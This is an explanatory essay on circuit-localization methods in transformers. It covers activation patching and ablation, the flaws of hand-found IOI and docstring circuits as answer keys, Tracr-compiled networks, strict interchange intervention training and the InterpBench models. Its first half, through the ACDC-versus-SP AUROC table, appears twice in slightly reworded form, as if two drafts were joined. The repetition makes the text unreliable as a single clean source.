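# Transformers Trained to Contain Known Circuits, and the Benchmarks That Rank Circuit-Localization Methods

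## Circuits and the problem of checking them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by recovering, from a network's weights and internal activity, the algorithm that turns its inputs into outputs. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. Researchers usually pick one narrow task, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that carries it out, called a circuit. At first they found circuits by hand. Since 2023, a growing number of algorithms have proposed circuits automatically, a process called circuit localization or circuit discovery. These algorithms are hard to compare because nobody knows in advance which circuit an ordinary network uses.

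### From transformer to graph

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. At each position, it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token and its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its result.

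Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Textbook descriptions stack the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running the heads independently and summing what they produce. So the stream that enters any layer is a plain sum:

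stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

Because it is a sum, one can take it apart. The input to a late head contains a separate term from every earlier component, and an experimenter can alter one of those terms and leave the others as they were. Draw each component as a node and each such term as an edge, and the transformer becomes a computation graph, in which edges can skip over any number of layers. (Each component also normalizes the stream before reading it, which complicates the picture a little.)

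An attention head has query, key and value inputs. It compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and how well they match determines where the head attends. The value vectors determine what information it moves from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing where it attends or what information it moves, and these are different roles in an algorithm. Most fine-grained graphs give the query, key and value inputs separate edges.

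GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is a standard research subject in this field, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Counting as above gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 32,923. The difference of 432 is three per head, which fits the paper's treatment of query, key and value as separate nodes. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone claims is responsible for a task, and it may have a few dozen edges or a thousand.

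### One sentence and its counterfactual

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Researchers measure performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

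The counterfactual input is a second sentence, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". It has the same grammar, but no name repeats, so the rule does not apply.

An interchange intervention combines the two. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence, replacing one chosen activation with its stored value and recomputing everything downstream. Suppose the chosen activation is the output of a head that marks the second "John" as a repeated name. In the counterfactual sentence, that position holds "Charlie", which has not appeared before, so the stored value lacks this mark. If the difference between "Mary" and "John" shrinks after the swap, the head contributed to it. The same method can test a single edge by giving one later component the counterfactual term in its sum while all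 other later components still receive the original term.

This is also called activation patching, though that term is looser. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also covers replacing an activation with zeros, noise or some other fixed value. When the purpose is to remove a component's contribution, researchers call the intervention ablation, and types of ablation differ in what they substitute for that contribution.

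Counterfactual ablation is the interchange intervention just described. Its advantage is that it uses only values the network could have produced. However, it removes only the information that differs between the two sentences and leaves what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Mueller and colleagues therefore hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If one name is replaced with a random one, the question becomes how the model ranks the indirect object above a random name, which is not quite the same as how it produces the indirect object.

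Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, and the choice of inputs again matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved the information they wanted to erase. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the crudest option, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Some later work learns a replacement value by optimization.

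The choice of ablation method can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of individual neurons, reports that zero ablation and resampling (substituting values from other inputs) give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### The hand-found circuit as an answer key

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. If it does, that is evidence that the circuit is sufficient under that ablation, but the circuit may not be the mechanism the model uses. To know whether a test can identify that mechanism, researchers would have to try the test on circuits already known to be correct or incorrect. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *INTERPBENCH* that no such circuits are available for the models people care about.

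The early substitute was circuits that people had carefully worked out by hand, above all the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using path patching (an interchange intervention restricted to chosen paths out of a head) to find the heads that directly affect the logit difference, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the running example, some heads at the second "John" detect the repetition. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the "name mover" heads, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy the name they attend to.

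This was an impressive piece of work, and it makes a poor answer key. Wang and colleagues say plainly that it is incomplete. Their circuit on its own reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, which sounds close. But when they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had been idle took over the job. They added eight of these to the circuit and then tried something harder: remove a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare what is left. If C contains everything relevant, then

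|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should stay small for every K, where F is the average logit difference. For random sets it did. For sets chosen by a greedy search it rose as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The study also left the MLP blocks alone, although knocking out all of those after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

The evidence for the IOI circuit's edges is weaker than the evidence for its heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the circuit is specified by its edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating nodes. Conmy and colleagues therefore had to construct the list of edges they scored against. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the published diagram had an arrow, then added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. This produced 1,041 edges, most of which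 nobody had tested individually.

Another of Conmy and colleagues' reference circuits, which completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model, did worse. Its discoverers had proposed 39 edges but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ablated everything outside their own 37-edge reconstruction, the average logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model. The negative value means that the circuit, on average, gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one.

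Checking automatic methods against these circuits is also somewhat circular. Humans found the circuits by patching activations and watching a metric, and the automatic methods do the same or estimate the effect of patching. Agreement between the two may therefore reflect a shared blind spot. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. At a permissive setting, ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, returned several heads that the IOI study does not list. They called these heads extraneous, which may be right, but it is hard to be sure because the reference circuit is known to be incomplete. In the docstring task, ACDC found a head that was missing from the original hand-made circuit, and the people who had made that circuit later added it.

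Even a flawless reference would leave a problem, since more than one subgraph may reproduce the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler version of their circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, differed from the full model's logit difference by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports multiple circuits that replicate the network's behaviour with zero error.

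The same thing happens in language models of moderate size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), varying only how common the copied tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure but largely worked on one another's inputs, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. If a method can return such different circuits for the same computation, a missing edge is weak evidence of a mistake.

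### Scoring methods against the hand-found circuits

These references were still the best available for some years, and Conmy and colleagues used them for the first systematic comparison. They treated localization as a classification problem, in which a good method includes the edges in the reference circuit and leaves out the rest. Varying a method's strictness gives a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The area under this curve, called the edge AUROC, is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

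The main comparison was between ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal worsens a chosen metric, and subnetwork probing (SP), which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. For both methods, the metric was either the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, or the task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. The table gives the edge AUROC that Conmy and colleagues report for three language-model tasks. In the "Greater-Than" task, the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

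| Task | Counterfactual ablation, KL divergence | Counterfactual ablation, task metric | Zero ablation, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC 0.869, SP 0.823 | ACDC 0.589, SP 0.707 | ACDC 0.539, SP 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | ACDC 0.853, SP 0.806 | ACDC 0.461, SP 0.812 | ACDC 0.701, SP 0.163 |
| Docstring | ACDC 0.982, SP 0.937 | ACDC 0.972, SP 0.942 | ACDC 0.906, SP 0.428 |

With KL divergence and counterfactual ablation, ACDC scored highest on all three tasks, by about 0.05. With the task metric, SP scored higher than ACDC on two of the three, one of them by a wide margin. An older method that ranks components by their gradients scored 0.836 on IOI with the task metric, higher than both. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC the best overall in their main text, but in the appendix they called the results mixed and conceded that their "ground truth" was not fully reliable. I would put more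 weight on the appendix, if only because three tasks with doubtful reference circuits are not enough to show that a lead of 0.05 is meaningful.

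## Circuits and the problem of checking them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, from a trained neural network's weights and internal activity, the algorithm that turns its inputs into outputs. Much of this work studies transformers, the architecture of current language models, and it usually takes one narrow behaviour at a time. Researchers pick a task, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that carries it out, which they call a circuit. At first they found circuits by hand. Since 2023, a growing number of algorithms have proposed circuits automatically, and this search is called circuit localization or circuit discovery. These algorithms are hard to evaluate because nobody knows in advance which circuit an ordinary network uses.

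### From transformer to graph

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. At each position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Every layer then adds something to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a result, while the stream itself does no processing.

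Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. The original description of the transformer stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running the heads independently and summing what they produce. So the stream that enters any layer is a plain sum:

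stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

Because it is a sum, one can take it apart. The input to a late head contains a separate term from every earlier component, and an experimenter can alter one of those terms and leave the others as they were. Draw each component as a node and each such term as an edge, and the transformer becomes a computation graph, in which edges can skip over any number of layers. (Each component also normalizes the stream before reading it, which complicates the picture a little.)

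Each attention head has three inputs: the query, key and value. The head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and the match determines where the head attends. The value vectors determine what information it takes from those positions. An earlier component can therefore change where a head attends or what information it takes, and these are different roles in an algorithm. More detailed graphs give the query, key and value inputs separate edges.

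GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers in this field often use as a test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Counting as above gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at 32,923. The extra 432 edges amount to three per head, which fits the paper's treatment of query, key and value as separate nodes. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that someone claims is responsible for a task, and it may have a few dozen edges or a thousand.

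### One sentence and its counterfactual

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model can solve this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Researchers measure performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

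The counterfactual input is a second sentence, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". It has the same grammar, but no name repeats, so the rule doesn't apply.

An interchange intervention combines the two. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence, replacing one activation with its stored value and recomputing everything downstream. Suppose the activation comes from a head that marks the second "John" as a repeat. In the counterfactual sentence that position holds "Charlie", which is new, so the stored value lacks that mark. If the swap shrinks the difference between "Mary" and "John", the head mattered. To test a single edge, the experimenter puts the counterfactual term into the sum that one later component receives and leaves the original term in the sums for all other later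 components.

Activation patching is a looser name for this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that it also covers replacing an activation with zeros, noise or some other off-distribution value. Researchers call the replacement ablation when its purpose is to remove what a component contributes, and the kinds of ablation differ in what they put in its place.

Counterfactual ablation is the interchange intervention just described. It is appealing because the patched component only takes values it could really have produced. But it removes only the information that differs between the two sentences and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing one name with a random one tests how the model prefers the indirect object to a random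 name, which is not quite how it produces the indirect object.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, and here too the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over IOI sentences, which always repeat a name, the average would have preserved the information they wanted to remove. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the crudest option, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Some later methods optimize the replacement value.

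The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. In a study of individual neurons, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling (substituting values from other inputs) give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### The hand-found circuit as an answer key

To test a whole circuit, researchers leave it intact, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the model still does the task. If it does, that is evidence that the circuit is sufficient under that ablation, but it does not settle whether the circuit is the mechanism the model uses. To know whether a test can settle that, researchers would have to try it on circuits already known to be true or false. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *INTERPBENCH* that nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about.

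The early substitute for a known circuit was one that researchers had carefully worked out by hand, above all the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, an interchange intervention restricted to chosen paths out of a head. They looked first for the heads that directly affect the logit difference, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the running example, some heads at the second "John" detect the repetition. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy what they attend to.

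This was an impressive piece of work, and it makes a poor answer key. For a start it is incomplete, as Wang and colleagues say themselves. The finished circuit, on its own, reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, which sounds close. But eight of its heads are there only because of a surprise during testing: when all the name movers were out of action, the logit difference fell by just 5%, since backup heads that do not normally copy the name took over the job. That raised the worry that other understudies remained unfound. So they tried something harder, which was to remove a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare what is left. If C contains everything relevant, then

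|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should stay small for every K, where F is the average logit difference. For random sets it did. For sets that a greedy search picked out it rose as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The study also left the MLP blocks alone, although knocking out all of those after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

The evidence for the IOI circuit's edges is weaker than the evidence for its heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the circuit is a claim about edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating nodes. Conmy and colleagues needed a list of edges to score against, so they constructed one, partly by inferring them from the published diagram. Wherever the diagram had an arrow between two classes of heads, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second. They then added all the connections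 between these heads and the MLP blocks, for a total of 1,041 edges.

Another of their reference circuits, which completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model, performed worse. Its discoverers had proposed a set of edges but lacked the software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues ran their 37-edge reconstruction with everything else ablated, its average logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the full model. This means the reference circuit, on average, scored the wrong completion higher than the right one.

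Checking automatic methods against these circuits is also partly circular. Humans found the circuits by patching activations and watching a metric, and most automatic methods do the same or estimate the effect of patching, so the two may agree because they miss the same things. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. At a permissive setting, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, returned several heads that the IOI study does not list. They called these heads extraneous, which may be right, but it is hard to be sure with an incomplete reference. In the docstring task, ACDC found a head missing from the original hand-made circuit, and the people who made that circuit later added it.

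Even a flawless reference would leave a problem, since more than one subgraph may perform the task. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler version of their 26-head circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came closer to the full model's logit difference, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports multiple circuits in small networks that replicate the network's behaviour with zero error.

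The same thing happens in larger language models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but they largely worked on one another's inputs, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. If a method's output can vary this much with no detectable change in what the circuit computes, a missing edge is weak evidence of a mistake.

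### Scoring methods against the hand-found circuits

These references were nevertheless the best available for a time, and Conmy and colleagues based their comparison of methods on them. They treated localization as a classification problem, in which a good method includes the edges that belong to the reference circuit and leaves out the rest. Varying how strict each method is gives a curve of true positives against false positives. The area under this curve, called the edge AUROC, is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

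The main comparison was between ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal worsens a chosen metric, and subnetwork probing (SP), which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. The metric for both was either the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, or the task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. The table gives the edge AUROC that Conmy and colleagues report for three language-model tasks. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

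| Task | Counterfactual ablation, KL divergence | Counterfactual ablation, task metric | Zero ablation, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC 0.869, SP 0.823 | ACDC 0.589, SP 0.707 | ACDC 0.539, SP 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | ACDC 0.853, SP 0.806 | ACDC 0.461, SP 0.812 | ACDC 0.701, SP 0.163 |
| Docstring | ACDC 0.982, SP 0.937 | ACDC 0.972, SP 0.942 | ACDC 0.906, SP 0.428 |

With KL divergence and counterfactual ablation, ACDC leads on all three tasks by about 0.05. With the task metric, SP beats ACDC on two of the three, by a wide margin on Greater-Than. On IOI with the task metric, an older method that ranks components by their gradients beats both, scoring 0.836. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC the best overall in their main text but called the picture mixed in the appendix. The appendix's judgment is safer, because they conceded that their "ground truth" was not fully reliable,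 and a lead of 0.05 on only three such tasks is not enough to show that ACDC is better.

For two further tasks in the comparison, the correct circuit was known with certainty because Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, had produced the networks. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with counterfactual ablation. Since the reference circuits were correct, the low scores were due to the method and its settings.

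Later benchmarks address this problem in two ways. Gupta and colleagues train small transformers to run a chosen algorithm in chosen components, using strict interchange intervention training, and then check whether a method identifies the right edges. They train these networks rather than compile them because compiled networks, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights. Mueller and colleagues use ordinary language models, with no known circuit to compare against. They ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, at a range of circuit sizes. The first approach provides a known circuit, but only in small networks that each do a single thing. The second can be applied to the models people want to understand, but a circuit can score well and still leave out heads the model uses, as the simplified IOI circuit did.

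## How a chosen circuit is trained into a transformer

To plant a circuit, researchers write a short program for an algorithm that a transformer could run, then compile it into a network in which they know the purpose of every weight. They then train a second network to do the same computation in the same places. Gupta and colleagues call the second network semi-synthetic because gradient descent sets its weights, as in any trained model, but researchers chose its circuit in advance.

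### From program to weights

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language for writing programs that a transformer could run. RASP leaves out the matrices but keeps the architecture's limits on how information can move between positions, so a programmer can work out the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads that a transformer would need to run a given program. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on the same tasks in the ordinary way, these counts helped predict how many layers and heads the networks needed, which is some evidence that RASP is a fair guide to what transformers do.

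Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per position. The two built-in sequences are `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers. For the input "hello", `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A program can build new sequences with two kinds of operation, each corresponding roughly to one part of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies a function to each entry separately, as an MLP block does, so `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. It uses a selector, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which positions each position reads from, and averages a sequence over the marked positions. With the sequence [10, 20, 30], a position that selects only the first entry receives 10, and a position that selects the first two receives 15.

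A three-line program, `frac_prevs`, uses both kinds of operation. At each position it computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes a 1 wherever the token is x and a 0 elsewhere. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros at the marked positions.

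*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The compiler first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and lists every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Then it translates the operations one by one. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which works as a lookup table if the values are categories and as a piecewise linear approximation if they are numbers. A select-aggregate operation becomes an attention head, in which the selector determines where the head attends and the aggregate step determines what it takes from there. Next, the compiler arranges these blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal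 to all the others, and reserves them in every layer. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

A real attention head cannot select positions with ones and zeros, because its softmax spreads some attention over every position. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which gives the selected positions nearly equal weights and the others almost none. If a position selects nothing, the head attends to a special token at the start of the sequence.

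The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. There are two layers, each with attention followed by an MLP block, but the first attention layer and the last MLP block do nothing. They are there only because the two kinds of block have to alternate. On the input "x a c x", the network computes the following:

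| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, from the first MLP block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can read the circuit directly off the program. The first MLP block reads the tokens from the embedding. The head in the second layer reads `is_x` from that MLP block as its value input, and reads the positions from the embedding as its query and key inputs. The output then reads what the head wrote. We can be certain that no other component is in the circuit, because Tracr gave the others no function.

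### What compiled weights lack

The same tidiness makes compiled networks a poor place to test circuit localization. As Gupta and colleagues point out, most of their weights and activations are zero. The task uses only a small part of the activations. An unused component already outputs exactly zero, so zero ablation doesn't change its output. This may be why ACDC worked better with zero ablation on its compiled circuits than on the language-model tasks.

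Compiled networks also have no superposition, in which a trained network seems to represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions. Tracr keeps every variable in separate dimensions, so anyone can interpret the network just by looking at its residual stream. A method could exploit this and then fail on ordinary models. A method might also fail on compiled models because it depends on some property that only real models have. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum bar. They add that RASP cannot express computations in which a component makes some next tokens a little more likely and others a little less, as many components in language-model circuits do.

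They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by freezing the compiled weights and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The loss measured errors in the final output and in the output of every layer. This worked well for `frac_prevs`, which needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. At 8 dimensions, the network had dropped the embeddings of irrelevant letters and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions, much as one would expect from superposition.

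For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled network was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The compiled network stores the place each number should move to as a category, with one dimension per possible place, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. The compressed network therefore departed from the program even though the loss compared every layer, and Lindner and colleagues concede that their labels no longer described it exactly. Gupta and colleagues also object that compression does not change the network's structure, so a component that was all zeros before is still all zeros afterwards.

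### Training a network to respond like the program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) instead trains all the weights from scratch and checks the computation by intervening on it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) for a different purpose. They wanted to make networks generalize better by building in structure that people already understood, and they tried it on images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences.

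The method needs a high-level model, the algorithm, and a low-level model, the network to train. Before training, the experimenter assigns each variable of the algorithm to a component of the network, called an aligned node. In the `frac_prevs` algorithm, the variable `is_x` might be assigned to the MLP block in the first layer and the variable `frac_prevs` to an attention head in the second.

Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. The experimenter applies matching interchange interventions to the two models: both run on the base, while one variable V of the algorithm and its aligned node Π(V) in the network take their values from the source. Because the algorithm is a program, anyone can compute what it outputs after the swap, and that output becomes the label for the network. Write H for the algorithm, L for the network, and IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of model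 M on b when V has its value from s. The loss is then

Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) ), summed over pairs b, s.

The patched value comes from the same network that receives it, so the gradient flows back through both the source run and the base run. Each update therefore changes both how the network computes the variable on the source input and how it uses the variable on the base input.

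A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny linear network for the logical AND of two inputs, where true is 1 and false is 0:

h₁ = 0.45 x₁ + 0.05 x₂

h₂ = 0.05 x₁ + 0.5 x₂

The algorithm has two variables, one for each input, and the nodes h₁ and h₂ are aligned with them. The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four input pairs. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and the first variable is swapped. The algorithm then has "true" twice and outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of values, so ordinary training would never have corrected the mistake.

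Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 possible swaps, and the network gets six of them wrong. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two models agree, here 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100%.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss falls to zero on all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that intervening on an aligned node always has the same effect on the output as intervening on the corresponding variable. The converse does not hold, since the AND network still had some loss when its accuracy reached 100%.

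### What IIT leaves unchecked

For anyone who wants an answer key, this guarantee has a hole in it. It concerns the aligned nodes, and IIT never intervenes on any others. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network outputs A + B + C, where

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x.

A is the aligned node. The network computes the function correctly, since B and C cancel. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, patching the nodes gives these outputs:

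| Node that takes its value from x = 4 | Network's output | Output it should give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C together | 5 | 5 |

Patching A gives 14, which matches the algorithm's output when its variable takes the value from the source. The outputs also match for every other pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero, even though B and C affect the output. A zero loss requires B + C to be the same for every input, because A(s) + B(b) + C(b) must equal 3s + 2 for every pair. But B and C can still carry information that cancels when they are added.

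This would make a benchmark unreliable. Patching components one at a time would show that patching B changes the output from 5 to 8, so a localization method that works this way would include B in the circuit. Scoring against the answer key would count that as an error, even though B does affect the network's output.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues propose as the remedy, adds a strictness loss. It takes a node N that is not aligned with any variable, gives it its value from the source, and compares the network's output with y_b, the correct output for the base:

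strictness loss = Loss( y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, N) )

With squared error, patching B in the example gives a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9, and the loss reaches zero only when patching B has no effect. SIIT also has a behaviour loss, Loss( y_b, L(b) ), which compares the network's output without interventions to the correct output. This keeps the network from doing well under interventions while doing worse on the task. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the counterpart of IIA for the non-aligned nodes. It measures the share of cases in which patching such a node leaves the output unchanged.

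### One node at a time, or several

The original training procedure updates the network's weights three times for each pair of inputs. The first update draws one variable of the algorithm at random and applies the IIT loss. The second draws a single non-aligned node and applies the strictness loss. The third runs the network without any intervention and applies the behaviour loss. Each loss has its own coefficient.

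Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 16 models on which they first compared localization methods. For 69 models they added later, they instead summed the three losses and updated the weights once, which made training more stable. They also selected each non-aligned node with 50% probability and patched all the selected nodes together, rather than patching them one at a time.

The second change addresses backup behaviour, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. If several non-aligned nodes can replace one another, patching only one changes nothing because the others compensate. Only intervening on them together would reveal that they matter.

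Joint patching also has a drawback. In the example, patching B and C together returns the output to 5, so the strictness loss is zero. If each node has a 50% chance of selection, half of the draws contain both or neither, and those draws do not penalize the network. The original version selects one of the two every time, so it always detects the error. With random subsets, B alone or C alone will still be patched often enough during training, so the new rule is probably better overall. The change does mean that the first 16 models were never tested for backups during training, while the later 69 were.

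Neither version prevents nodes outside the circuit from contributing a constant. If the example instead has A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0, the network still computes 3x + 2. Patching A with its value from x = 4 still gives 14, and patching B does nothing, because B is the same for every input. All three losses are zero, although B is outside the circuit and supplies the 2. Setting B to zero would change the output for x = 1 from 5 to 3. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that non-aligned nodes can contribute in this way. They also note that training makes these nodes constant on the task's own inputs, but possibly not on others.

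### The InterpBench models

InterpBench, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues built with SIIT, has 86 models:

| Models | Where the algorithm came from | How training patched the non-aligned nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | RASP programs written with GPT-4 | One at a time |
| 10 | RASP programs written with GPT-4 | Random subsets |
| 59 | RASP programs from TracrBench | Random subsets |
| 1 | A simplified IOI circuit, coded by hand | One at a time |

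In 2024, Thurnherr and Scheurer published TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs also written with the help of language models. For these 85 programs, the Tracr network is the high-level model, and the new network learns to match its output on each input.

The 16 main models perform simple tasks. One removes consecutive duplicates from a sequence, one flags spam by keyword, and one labels tokens as positive, negative or neutral according to their emojis. Two of the models, including one that computes a version of `frac_prevs`, output numbers, and the rest output categories.

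Many of the circuits must be very small. A large share of the TracrBench programs apply one function to every entry, such as squaring it or checking whether it is divisible by 3. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into a single MLP block, so such a program needs only one component. The main set seems similar. For eight of the 16 models, Gupta and colleagues list effects for the circuit's nodes that have no spread under interchange, mean or zero ablation. The most likely explanation is that each of these circuits has only one node. Finding one MLP block in a small network is much easier than recovering a circuit like the IOI circuit, and a benchmark score averaged over the models will reflect that.

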